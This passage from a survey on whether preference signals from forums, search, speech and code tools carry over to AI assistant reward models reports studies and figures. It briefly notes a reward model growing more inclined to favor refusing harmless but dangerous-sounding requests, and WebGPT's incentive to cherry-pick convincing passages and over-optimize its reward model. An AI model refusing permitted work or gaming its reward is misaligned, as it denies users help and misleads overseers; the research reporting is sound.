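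Neither acceptance nor copying was a good guide to how much a model helped. In chat, people using CodeLlama-34b finished tasks 22.8% faster than people using CodeLlama-7b (95% confidence interval 2.8% to 38.7%), although they copied its code slightly less often. Participants rated chat as more helpful than autocomplete, though they performed about equally well with both. Autocomplete users were 3 to 10 times more likely to accept a suggestion they had requested than one that appeared automatically. A developer who treats acceptance as a reward would need to record whether the user requested each suggestion, because users of a chat assistant request every response.

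### What programmers value in completions, edits and chat

Leaderboards and copying rates don't show which qualities people preferred. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) introduces TRACE, a method for identifying those qualities. The study used about 500 human choices from each of three settings: code completions from the editor extension, coding requests from Chatbot Arena, and edits, for which a programmer highlights code, describes a change and picks one of two results.

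In the first step, 13 automated judges chose between the same responses that users had compared. Two were reward models, and the others were language models prompted to pick a winner. The prompted judges saw each pair twice, once in each order. In the second step, a language model listed ways in which the paired responses differed, and three engineers explained their own preferences on 30 examples per setting. The team merged the results into a list of criteria, such as "conciseness and simplicity". In the third step, a language model scored every pair on every criterion, using −1 or 1 to show which response did better and 0 for a tie. The team then used logistic regression to estimate how strongly each criterion predicted the users' choices and each judge's choices.

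The table gives the best result in each setting. In the overall figure, a pair evidently counts as an error if the judge changes its choice when the order is reversed. The next column excludes those pairs. The last column shows how often the majority of a group of annotators agreed with the original user. This rate, called the *human ceiling*, limits the accuracy one can expect from a reward model.

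| Setting | Best overall accuracy | Best accuracy on order-consistent choices | Human agreement with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 60.8% (GRM-Gemma-2B) | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 83.3% |
| Editing | 47.0% (PairRM) | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 66.7% |
| Chat | 57.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) | 70.0% |

Guessing would score 50%, so no judge did well. In chat, Atla Selene 1 seems to come close to the human figure, but its accuracies imply that it chose consistently on only about 36% of the pairs. The human figures are rough because they rest on 30 examples, with 95% confidence intervals of about 66% to 93% for completion, 49% to 81% for editing and 52% to 83% for chat. These data don't show that people agree more about completions than about chat.

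The two reward models are the most relevant judges, but they are small and old. PairRM, from 2023, has 0.4 billion parameters and scored between 47% and 52% in all three settings. GRM-Gemma-2B, from 2024, scored 60.8% on completions, 45.8% on edits and 53.4% in chat. GRM-Gemma-2B's uneven scores would fit the idea that a single scoring rule can't serve every interface, but a weak model may also just be unreliable. The stronger general-purpose judges date from 2025 or earlier and have newer successors. The team did not fine-tune any judge on the users' choices or train a policy, so the results concern only ranking transfer.

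The regressions are more informative about tastes. When choosing completions, people gave more weight than the judges did to explicitness and clarity, and less to whether the code's logic matched the apparent purpose. In one example, the user chose a completion that spelled out the starting case of a calculation (`out[0] = 1`), while five of the eight judges with consistent answers chose one that left it implicit. In edits, people also gave clarity more weight than the judges did on average, although Skywork Critic gave it more weight than people did. In chat, people gave more weight than the judges did to detail specific to their problem, and less to explanations of the code.

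The differences between people and judges can be large. For completions, GPT-5's coefficient for explicitness was 0.50 lower than the human one, so being the more explicit response multiplied the odds of winning by a factor 39% smaller for GPT-5 than for people.

Programmers could have the same tastes in both settings and still produce these results, because each regression compares people with judges inside one setting, using a list of criteria made for that setting. A programmer with consistent tastes could easily want descriptive variable names in a file and no long explanation beside the code in a chat window. The typical chat response was 5,491 characters long and the typical completion 108, so there was far more explanation to object to in chat.

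Mittal and colleagues also filtered the votes in ways that affect the comparison. They kept only chat requests that resembled editing, which makes the tasks more similar but leaves out much of what people ask an assistant about code. For completions, they kept only votes for the second suggestion, because people who accept the first may have pressed Tab out of habit without looking at the other. This is reasonable, but it limits the completion data to the minority of votes in which someone made a more deliberate choice, which may be why other people agreed with those choices so often.

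### Searching the web and general chat

Responses from a search assistant contain something that most chat responses lack, which is links to sources. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people compared pairs of responses from models that can search the web. In seven weeks, the site collected 12,652 votes. To estimate what attracted them, the team added features of the responses to the Bradley-Terry model:

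log odds of A over B = strength of A − strength of B + Σ β × (difference in feature)

The differences were normalized so that the coefficients β are comparable. For about 800 conversations, a language model also checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was attached to.

| Feature | Coefficient β | Change in odds per normalized unit |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 | +33% |
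| Citations irrelevant to the claim | 0.273 | +31% |
| Length, all requests | 0.334 | +40% |
| Length, factual lookups | 0.156 | +17% |

Irrelevant citations correlated with votes almost as strongly as supporting ones did. Most users probably didn't open the links, so they knew only that the links were there. A reward model trained on these votes could learn to favor answers with links, whether or not the links support the answers. This would be useless in a voice assistant and harmful in any product whose users rely on the sources.

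The length coefficients are evidence that preferences depend on the request. People favored longer responses overall, but less than half as strongly when they wanted a single fact. A reward model trained on votes from an interface where people mostly want analysis or stories may therefore overvalue length in a search product, where many requests are for a single fact.

Miroyan and colleagues stress that all these coefficients are correlational. A model that searches more thoroughly may cite more pages and also write better responses, so people might have voted for the better response and ignored the links. The team did run one randomized comparison, in which the site showed citations in either a standard style or the model provider's style. The style had no significant effect on votes, so at least this part of the layout seems not to matter much.

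The same team also entered Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental, with and without web search, in both Search Arena and Text Arena, the general chat section of the same website.

| | Text Arena | Search Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Gemini with search against Gemini without | Search models against Gemini without search |
| Votes | 544 | 315 |
| Preferred the model with search | 143 | 126 |
| Preferred the model without search | 156 | 90 |
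| Ties | 245 | 99 |
| p-value | 0.244 | 0.009 |

People preferred models with search in the search interface but showed no clear preference in general chat. Excluding ties, they chose the models with search 58% of the time in Search Arena and 48% of the time in Text Arena.

This asymmetry could reflect a preference shift, but it could also come from a different mix of requests. In samples of 100 prompts, requests for current facts made up 61% in Search Arena and 25% in Text Arena. Suppose that in both places people choose the model with search 70% of the time for such requests and 45% of the time for everything else. That model would then win 60% of the votes in Search Arena and 51% in Text Arena. This gap of 9 points is nearly as large as the real one, even though preferences in the example are the same in both interfaces.

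The votes on factual lookups support this explanation. People preferred the models with search for these requests in both arenas (p = 0.012 in Text Arena and p = 0.00006 in Search Arena). The arenas also differed in which models were compared and whether citations were visible. Text Arena compared Gemini with search only to the same model without search, and hid the citations. Search Arena compared the version without search to models from several companies, and showed their citations. A developer who wants to reuse votes from general chat in a search product should therefore first reweight them by type of request, then check whether preferences still differ.

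### The same words, read or heard

The comparisons so far changed the responses along with the interface. In an extreme case, *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025) compared ordinary chat replies with interactive pages that a model built for each request. People preferred the pages to one chat model's replies in 84% of comparisons, but the share varied by topic and was only 50% for math-heavy material. The result shows that presentation and content together can change people's choices a great deal, but not how much each contributed.

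Speech allows a cleaner test, because a program can read a response aloud without changing a word. Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had GPT-4 answer 80 requests that people might make to a voice assistant. Annotators either read or listened to the answers and scored them from 0 to 2.

| Quality | Read | Heard |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 1.98 | 2.00 |
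| Helpfulness | 1.95 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.84 | 1.77 |
| Amount of information | 1.72 | 1.59 |
| Length | 1.70 | 1.44 |

The scores for relevance, helpfulness and correctness barely changed, and they were so close to the maximum that they had little room to change. The other three fell significantly. When annotators marked an answer down for its length, they found it too long 90% of the time. This preference shift is fairly specific, since people still wanted correct and relevant answers but had less patience for long ones. A reader can easily skim a forum answer that lists five ways to undo a git commit, but a listener has to sit through all five.

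These annotators scored answers one at a time. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, tested whether hearing a pair of responses changes which one people prefer. They took 100 prompts with two responses each from PRISM, a collection of real conversations with language models. They randomly assigned participants to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice, and kept the ratings of 94 people, which gave about nine ratings per response in each group. Readers and listeners gave the higher average rating to the same response for 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce.

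Two groups of readers would not agree perfectly either, so that result doesn't mean text preferences are worthless for speech. The paper doesn't report how often two such groups would agree, but its reliability figures allow a rough estimate. If readers and listeners had the same underlying preferences, and their average ratings separated the two responses to a prompt as reliably as they separated responses in general, the groups should have agreed on about 78 prompts. The expected number is probably lower, because part of that reliability comes from some prompts getting better responses than others. Many pairs were also close, and agreement rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner in both groups.

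Another of their results is harder to explain by noise. Their statistical model of the individual ratings fit significantly better (p < 0.001) when they let the effect of listening vary from prompt to prompt, although there was no overall shift across prompts. Listening therefore seems to have changed preferences in different directions for different requests. The winner changed for 68% of the 40 prompts that made sense only with the preceding conversation, and for 35% of those that stood alone. A developer can't fix this by subtracting a constant or penalizing length, because the correction would have to depend on the request.

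A standard increase in length raised the average rating by 4.9 points out of 100 among readers and 3.5 among listeners. Listeners also used the scale differently. When they declared a preference, their ratings for the two responses were 28 points apart on average, compared with 42 for readers. If a developer turned ratings into preference pairs by requiring a gap of at least 30 points, which suits the readers, many of the listeners' real preferences would count as ties. A more expressive voice also widened the gap between listeners' ratings, so the label depends on the voice as well as the words.

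Broukhim and colleagues come closest to isolating the interface, but their readers and listeners were different people. None of these studies shows how the same person judges the same responses in two interfaces. Random assignment makes readers and listeners alike on average, but with about nine people rating each response, a few unusual raters can change which response wins. Researchers could have the same people judge each pair in both interfaces, and some pairs twice in one interface, then compare how often their choices change in each case.

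## Do forum votes predict what users of a chat assistant prefer?

Researchers have tested forums more than any other source interface, because forums offer millions of free votes and often several answers to the same question. The earliest experiments, from 2021, tested starting-point transfer, which is whether votes could reduce the amount of paid feedback a reward model needs. Later experiments also tested ranking transfer, which is how well a reward model trained only on votes predicts the choices of chatbot users.

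### Preference pre-training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added a stage between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on human preferences. In this stage, called preference model pre-training, the model learned to score millions of pairs from public websites.

| Source | Text labeled better | Text labeled worse | Training pairs |
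|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | An answer with a higher score | A lower-scoring answer to the same question | 5.8 million |
| Reddit | A thread ending in a comment with more upvotes | The same thread ending in a comment with fewer | 1.1 million |
| Wikipedia | A section after an editor reversed suspected vandalism | The vandalized section | 1.4 million |

The Stack Exchange score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer. Answers with 24 and 40 upvotes both score 5 before the point for acceptance, so they could form a pair only if the asker had accepted one of them.

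The team then fine-tuned on small datasets, including the summary comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues, a test of common sense and five tests of moral judgment. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the earlier training stage clearly raised accuracy for models above about a billion parameters, but it did not seem to help smaller models. With 5,000 pairs, the benefit was smaller. The result shows that votes can be a useful starting point for other judgments about text, but none of these datasets contained choices by users of a chat assistant.

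Votes alone were not enough, however. Models that had learned only to pick the better text did well with very few fine-tuning examples, but with more examples they fell behind models that had skipped this training stage. Askell and colleagues suspect that the models had learned shallow cues such as length. The stage worked when each update also trained the model to predict the better text word by word. Word prediction without the pairs gave no benefit, so the pairs contributed too.

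The form of the pairs mattered too. The obvious approach is to train the model to score answer A above answer B. Askell and colleagues got better results by splitting each such pair into two comparisons:

"GOOD: A" should score above "BAD: A"

"BAD: B" should score above "GOOD: B"

Each comparison now has the same text on both sides, so training never directly compares A with B. The model learns which texts deserve the tag "good", but it doesn't learn one overall ranking of texts. After fine-tuning, this *binary* version was on average 5 percentage points more accurate than the ranked version with 500 pairs, and 2 points more accurate with 5,000.

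Their explanation is that a model that has learned the forum's ranking must unlearn part of it if the new task ranks texts differently. To test this, they put 676 two-letter symbols in a random order, pre-trained models on scrambled versions of that order, and fine-tuned them on the original. The more scrambled the pre-training order was, the more slowly the models learned the original. With enough scrambling, they did worse than a model with no pre-training. Pre-training on labels that marked the top half of the symbols "good" and the rest "bad" worked about as well as pre-training on a moderately scrambled order. Pre-training on votes from a forum with very different tastes could therefore do harm, and using binary labels reduces that risk but loses some detail.

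### Allowing for posting time

Older comments have had more time to collect votes. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which Ethayarajh and colleagues built from Reddit in 2022, accounts for this by including a pair of comments only if the preferred one was posted later and still received more upvotes. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) uses the same rule and the dataset's requirement that the preferred comment have at least twice as many votes as the other.

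If the later comment had fewer readers and still got a higher score, a larger net share of its readers must have approved of it. In the earlier git example, one answer had 20 votes and a better one posted a year later had 9. The rule would discard this pair, which avoids a wrong label but doesn't recover the right one. It also discards every pair in which the earlier comment won because it was better.

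The rule fails when the later comment had more readers. This can happen on Reddit, which sorts comments by score, if a few quick upvotes move a late comment to the top. The rule also doesn't correct for herding among people who read both comments.

### Answers written by chatbots

Forum members wrote nearly all the text in these datasets, but an assistant's reward model has to score text written by language models. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues at Microsoft (2023) found in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* that this difference can matter a lot. They trained a small reward model, with about 220 million parameters, on Stack Exchange votes. It gave ChatGPT's answers low scores compared with the top-voted human answers, but people who compared the two preferred ChatGPT's 57% of the time.

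The team also tested pairs in which language models had written both answers. They generated answers to 500 difficult research questions with GPT-4, ChatGPT and a weaker open model, Vicuna, and had at least three annotators judge each pair. The vote-trained reward model agreed with the majority only 38.3% of the time, which noise can't explain because guessing would give 50%. When GPT-4's answers competed with ChatGPT's, annotators preferred GPT-4's in 94% of pairs, and the reward model agreed with them in only 28%.

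Rosset and colleagues suggest three causes: the different style of model-written answers, noise in the votes, and the lack of truly irrelevant answers on Stack Exchange. They addressed these by adding new kinds of training pairs step by step.

| Training pairs | Agreement with annotators |
|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% |
| Plus answers to other, related questions as bad examples | 34.2% |
| Plus ChatGPT answers written with search results, preferred to those written without | 56.5% |
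| Plus ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors or irrelevant sources as bad examples | 65.9% |
| Plus ChatGPT's combinations of the two top-voted answers, preferred to lower-voted answers | 66.8% |

With the full set of pairs, the small model agreed with the annotators slightly more often than GPT-4, which agreed 65.4% of the time. Training on the irrelevant answers made the reward model much better at ranking human answers in a list that included off-topic ones, but it didn't help with model-written pairs. Agreement rose above chance only when the training data included text written by a language model. This suggests that response shift was the main problem, although the model also learned new standards from the added pairs, such as using evidence.

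The repair worked less well on about 17,600 pairs from WebGPT, an early model that answered questions by browsing the web. The small reward model's accuracy rose from 51.1% to 58.1%, while always choosing the longer answer would have scored 56.7%. Rosset and colleagues did not train an assistant on any of these reward models, so these results all concern ranking transfer.

### Three forums compared

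A larger model trained on the same kind of votes did not fail in this way. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained four reward models with 7 billion parameters, each on 800,000 pairs from a different source: Stack Exchange, Reddit, Quora, and Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the right response higher, with ArmoRM, an existing open reward model, for comparison.

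| Test | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Quora | Reddit | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 62.8 | 62.9 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 60.2 |
| Correct answers | 62.1 | 62.0 | 57.7 | 59.4 | 64.3 |
| RMB | 76.7 | 75.0 | 66.1 | 59.5 | 72.3 |
| RewardBench | 84.4 | 83.3 | 69.0 | 77.0 | 89.8 |
| RM-Bench | 72.5 | 75.0 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 75.4 |

The Chatbot Arena row matters most here because it records choices people made while using a chatbot. In the "correct answers" row, the right response is the one that matches a known solution. GPT-4 produced most of the labels for RMB, and the other two benchmarks mix tests of chat, code, mathematics and safety.

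A reward model trained on 800,000 preference pairs from Stack Exchange votes predicted the chat votes 62.8% of the time. Even the most accurate reward model in the paper reached only about 69%, and people disagree about many of the chat pairs. Two reward models the same size as the Stack Exchange model reached 62.1% after training on HelpSteer2, a set of only about 7,000 comparisons by trained annotators, and 65.5% after training on RLHFlow, a mixed collection of 800,000 preference pairs. For predicting chat votes, the Stack Exchange data was therefore about as useful as the much smaller HelpSteer2.

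Reddit did much worse, at 55.1%. Wang and colleagues attribute Stack Exchange's advantage to its stricter quality control. Differences in how long answers had been up to collect votes may also have contributed, since they sampled any two answers with different vote totals and don't describe correcting for posting time.

Wang and colleagues found that pairs with a wide gap in votes did not make consistently better training data than pairs with a narrow gap, even though wide gaps matched people's preferences more often for the images in *GuessTheKarma*. A model trained on pairs that differed by only one or two votes predicted chat votes 63.1% of the time, compared with 62.5% for pairs that differed by at least 11. Neither kind was consistently better on the other benchmarks. A wide gap may partly reflect a large audience, which would offset its greater reliability.

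Wang and colleagues also tried to clean the votes by keeping only pairs in which an existing reward model agreed with the voters. This raised the Quora-trained model's RewardBench accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4%, but it raised the Stack Exchange-trained model's accuracy on chat votes by less than a point. Models trained on the discarded pairs had roughly opposite preferences and predicted chat votes only 37% to 38% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should keep the disputed pairs, because those votes may express genuine preferences. But the filtering alone could produce these results. Even if the votes were random, keeping only those that matched the existing reward model would leave a dataset of that model's preferences. Gains from this kind of filtering are therefore weak evidence about the votes themselves.

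### What 15 million pairs improved

Wang and colleagues then trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and tracked their loss on three groups of tests as the training data grew.

In the *adversarial* tests, one response reads well but contains an error, misses the topic or leaves something out. Loss on these fell steadily for all three model sizes. In the *objective* tests, which have known answers in areas such as mathematics, code and science, the smallest model didn't improve, the middle one improved on only some, and the largest improved on all. The *subjective* tests used Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2's annotations and GPT-4's judgments. More forum data did not reduce the loss on these for any model, and sometimes the loss rose.

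The subjective tests are the closest to what users prefer, so this is a serious limit on ranking transfer. Wang and colleagues suspected that style was responsible, and tested this by combining the reward model's scores with measures of style:

R = α × (difference in reward score) + Σ β × (difference in style feature)

The style features were length and the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each test set, the team fitted the weights α and β to the labels, then compared the loss with and without the style terms. The style terms lowered the loss only slightly for HelpSteer2's trained annotators but substantially for Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4. The reduction also grew with training, because the reward model relied less and less on style while the chat voters' preferences stayed the same.

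The team saw this change in the forum data. Early in training, the model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then stayed about level on the pairs where the longer answer won, while it kept rising on the others. The model first learned a crude rule that longer answers are better, then gradually learned the exceptions.

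Style explains only part of the problem. With the style terms included, the largest model predicted chat votes better than the middle one, but more training data still brought no improvement. For ranking transfer, the unadjusted figures are the relevant ones. If chat users like long answers because they find them more useful, length is part of the preference that the reward model should predict, and a developer who adjusts for it is measuring agreement with what users might have chosen if they had ignored length.

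However, users sometimes prefer wrong answers. In one Chatbot Arena example, the prompt asked whether a + c must divide b + d whenever a divides b and c divides d. The voter preferred a response that claimed to prove the statement over one that gave a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. The forum-trained model scored the correct response 2.6 higher, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a predicted 93% probability that forum voters would prefer it. A benchmark of user votes counts this as an error by the reward model, although a developer would probably want the assistant to give the correct answer.

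### Fine-tuning after the votes

Wang and colleagues also used the vote-trained model as a starting point, as Askell and colleagues had. They describe comparing two answers directly, without the "good" and "bad" tags or the added word prediction, so both may matter less with larger models and more data. The table shows the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy after fine-tuning on three datasets, first without the forum stage and then with it. None of the figures are adjusted for style.

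| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Chatbot Arena votes | Correct mathematics answers | Well-written but flawed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | 62.2 → 65.5 | 69.7 → 76.6 | 76.3 → 85.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 84.5 → 85.9 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | 67.6 → 68.3 | 79.1 → 82.5 | 83.2 → 81.9 |

The benefit for chat votes was 3.3 points with the smallest dataset and 0.7 with the largest. With 7,000 careful comparisons, the forum stage gave about three-fifths of the improvement that came from using RLHFlow's 800,000 pairs instead. Gains in mathematics were larger and lasted longer as the fine-tuning data grew. Safety results were mixed. During the forum stage, the model also became more likely to favor refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

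This is good evidence for starting-point transfer, but the fine-tuning data came from general collections of preferences. A developer would fine-tune on judgments from their own users, whose requests may differ more from both the forum posts and the benchmarks.

### Shared taste or competent text?

The most surprising result is that votes on the mathematics board predicted chat votes as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange did. Votes from the programming board did about as well, at 63.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic", which would mean that people who vote on proofs want much the same things from an answer as people who chat about recipes.

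A more modest explanation is that forum votes may mostly teach a model to recognize competent text, meaning answers that address the question, are coherent and contain few errors. People prefer competent answers in any interface, so the model would predict preferences with some accuracy in all of them without having learned anyone's tastes. This would also explain why more votes improved results on the objective and adversarial tests but not on the subjective ones.

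Some of the data from Askell and colleagues fits this explanation. Removing vandalism from Wikipedia involves hardly any taste, yet pre-training on it also helped later fine-tuning. They also made a version of the Reddit data that labeled a popular human comment as better and text from a language model as worse. This version transferred better than the original votes to the common-sense test and somewhat better to summaries. Both tests contain model-written text, which may have given it an advantage.

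A more direct test is to train a reward model without any votes. Fan, Li and colleagues did this in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (2026), using web pages about mathematics that nobody had judged. They cut each passage into a beginning and a continuation, and trained the model to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages in the same batch.

With one 3-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, by 7.7 points on average. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points in mathematics and by 5.4 in safety, even though the training pages weren't about safety. The final accuracy was only 36.2%, compared with an average of about 26% for untrained versions of the model. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter starting model, accuracy reached 57.0%.

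On the original RewardBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 73.8%, higher than the model Wang and colleagues trained on Quora votes (69.0%) but lower than those trained on Reddit (77.0%) and Stack Exchange (84.4%). The comparison is rough because the starting models and scoring procedures differed somewhat. The forum-trained models were also trained on far more text, probably more than a hundred times as much. Even so, a reward model trained without votes can achieve much of the same accuracy on this benchmark.

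The training data may also reflect votes indirectly. Fan and colleagues show one training example from a question-and-answer forum, a thread about a principle of optics. Many such sites place the most popular answer directly below the question, so a model that learns which text follows a question could learn a little about votes from the order of the page.

Fan and colleagues did not test their model on chat users' choices, so their results can't show how much of the 62.8% for Stack Exchange comes from competence alone. A developer could find out by training one reward model on forum votes and another on the same forum's text without votes, then comparing them on the same chat votes.

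### Differences between communities

If reward models learned only competence from votes, it would not matter which community cast them. To test whether it does, Kumar and colleagues collected over a million preference pairs from 187 Reddit communities in a dataset called ComPRed, and trained reward models with and without the community's name in the input.

| Topic | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
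|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |

The community's name added at most 1.2 points, so most of what the reward models could predict was common to the communities within each topic. Community tastes may have a larger effect, because a post often reveals where it comes from. A model can probably infer that a question about hunting rifles comes from a gun politics community without being given the name. The dataset has no pair of comments that two communities both voted on, so it can't be used to measure directly how often communities disagree.

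The community's name mattered more when Kumar and colleagues trained policies with direct preference optimization, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. They generated responses using either the correct community's name or the name of a random community on the same topic, then asked GPT-4 which response would get more upvotes in the correct community. Responses written for the random community won 48% of the time in finance but only 41% in politics. So a policy trained on votes does learn something about a community's tastes where values differ.

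Human judges also favored the policy trained with community names over one trained on the same votes without them, by 46.5% to 37.1%. But the judges were guessing which response would get more upvotes, and 42% of them were not even occasional users of the community. Their answers are evidence about Reddit votes and don't show what the judges themselves would want from an assistant.

Reward models from Kumar and colleagues predicted votes within Reddit 63% to 66% of the time, while the Reddit-trained model from Wang and colleagues predicted chat votes only 55% of the time. Kumar and colleagues used clearer pairs and a different starting model, which accounts for some of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that many patterns in Reddit votes don't apply to chat. The most plausible reading of all this evidence is that reward models learn a good deal about competence from forum votes, and that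 this transfers to chat, but that they also learn some local tastes that often don't transfer.

### From reward models to assistants

The hardest test of forum votes is whether training an assistant on them improves it. Wang and colleagues came closest to this test with two experiments. In the first, they drew 256 responses per prompt from a chat model and kept the one that the vote-trained reward model scored highest. The selected responses became shorter as the reward model was trained on more forum data. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, results on Arena-Hard, whose automated judge is instructed to value concise answers, kept improving until about 10 million pairs. Results on AlpacaEval, whose judge is asked only to pick the best output from a human perspective, peaked at 0.6 million pairs. The shift toward shorter responses therefore helped or hurt results depending on the judge's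 instructions.

In the second experiment, the researchers trained two reward models on the company's own preference data, one of which had first gone through the forum stage. They then used each to train a 32-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The forum stage raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 in code, from 73.5 to 78.1 in creative writing and from 61.2 to 66.2 in following instructions. The AlpacaEval score rose only from 90.9 to 91.0.

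The comparison between the two reward models matters because reinforcement learning can raise scores even with a poor reward. When Fan and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 42.0% with their reward model and to 39.9% with an untrained version of it. Their reward model therefore accounted for only 2.1 points of the 15.2-point gain. A developer who compared the policy only with its earlier self would have overestimated that contribution by a factor of about seven.

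Wang and colleagues avoided this mistake, so the forum stage probably helped their policy. But automated judges assessed the results, and the final reward models had learned from the company's preference data as well as from votes. The experiment therefore adds support for starting-point transfer, the best-supported of the three senses. Ranking transfer from votes alone is modest for Stack Exchange, weak for Reddit, and can reverse when a small reward model scores text written by language models. None of these experiments tested optimization transfer by asking an assistant's users whether training on forum votes had improved it. A developer with forum votes and a few thousand judgments from their own users has good reason to train on the votes first, but much less reason to rely on them alone.

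## Do signals from search, recommendation and customer support carry over to assistants?

Forum votes at least apply to whole written answers. A click in a search engine applies to a link, time spent in an entertainment app applies to the whole app, and whether a support case is marked closed depends partly on how the company keeps its records. Developers have trained language models on feedback from all three sources, but they usually tested the models in the product that supplied the feedback, and in most cases the product's owner ran the test.

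### Paid comparisons of researched answers

The best-known early search assistant trained on human feedback did not use click data. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 examples of people using the browser to answer questions. Hired labelers then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, which came with passages quoted from web pages. About 98% of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit community for simple explanations.

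The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 answers. People preferred the selected answers to the same model's ordinary ones 68% of the time. The figure for reinforcement learning against the reward model was 58%, and adding it to best-of-64 sampling helped little. As one explanation, the team suggests that reinforcement learning could over-optimize the reward model more easily because the reward model's training data came mostly from models that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

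Nakano and colleagues worried that their detailed labeling criteria might not match what real users want. So they removed the citations and asked new contractors, with minimal instructions, to compare the model's answers with the top-voted Reddit answers. The contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. This is mildly encouraging for optimization transfer, since both the instructions and the display had changed. But the model differed from Reddit's members in many ways besides its reward, and the contractors had not asked the questions themselves.

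The assistant had more trouble when the questions changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true, better than GPT-3 but worse than people. It sometimes quoted very unreliable pages, and in one case it answered that "you can make a wish come true by the power of thought". The team suspects that the change in questions was responsible. Their procedure also created an incentive to cherry-pick passages that labelers would find convincing, because labelers judged the model's claims against evidence it had chosen.

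### Clicks when the answer is already on the page

Search companies have far more clicks than comparisons from paid raters, but a click indicates success only if people need to open a page to get what they want. When a language model writes the answer at the top of the results, a satisfied searcher can read it and leave without clicking, which search researchers call *good abandonment*.

In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) asked trained judges to review recordings of whole search sessions and decide whether each query had succeeded.

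| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Share successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher clicked a result | 4,684 | 325 | 93.5% |
| Searcher clicked nothing | 1,008 | 887 | 53.2% |

The sample deliberately includes many difficult sessions, so these rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The judges inferred success from the searchers' behavior rather than asking them. Still, a click was a fairly good sign of success in this sample. The absence of a click was nearly worthless as a label, because treating every unclicked answer as bad would have been wrong more than half the time.

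Hwang and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish successful searches from failed ones, using scrolling, time on the page, and whether the searcher rephrased the query in a way that suggests a struggle. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 75%. Based on the counts in the table, a crude rule that treats every click as a success and everything else as a failure would have scored about 78%. The classifier is more useful for queries without a click, where it scored 68% and the crude rule can't tell successes from failures.

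In one randomized experiment, a search engine's new ranking model raised click measures, but predicted good abandonment (users leaving without clicking because the results page answered their question) fell, and overall success did not improve significantly. In another experiment, a change to the search engine reduced clicks while good abandonment rose. Training a policy on clicks would have rewarded the first change and penalized the second.

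Developers could not simply reuse the classifier in a chat assistant either. Even within search, the Microsoft team does not use it when an experiment changes which page observations or other inputs are available. A chat window has no list of results to scan, so developers would need new human judgments to learn what scrolling or silence means there.

Generated answers also make it harder to tell what went wrong. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NExT-Search*, point out that a click on an ordinary results page gives feedback on one document. An AI search engine splits the question into parts, retrieves passages and writes an answer, but users typically give only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the final text. A thumbs-down doesn't show which step failed. They propose letting users inspect and correct each step, but have not tested this.

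Another option is to record more detailed behavior than clicks. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) describes a reward model that uses people's mouse and eye movements as they read generated answers. Because it needs those movements as input, it can't score an answer that nobody has read, though scoring such answers is the main purpose of a reward model. Developers must therefore show new answers to users in every round of training.

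### Clicks as a reward for generated text

Companies have had more success training models on clicks when the model writes something meant to be clicked, such as the suggested follow-up questions that many assistants show below each answer. A click on one means that the user wants to ask it. That is close to the suggestion's purpose, so the click needs much less interpretation than one beside a finished answer.

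The click signal is still noisy. *CTR-Guided Generative Query Suggestion in Conversational Search* (Min, Huang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) compares direct preference optimization on raw clicks with the same method on predicted click rates. The predictions came from a small model trained on two weeks of logs, with the suggestion's position as one of its inputs. The table gives results for general suggestions.

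| Training signal | Change in click rate | Relevance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 80.5 | 85.6 |
| Raw clicks | −1.4% | 80.9 | 83.9 |
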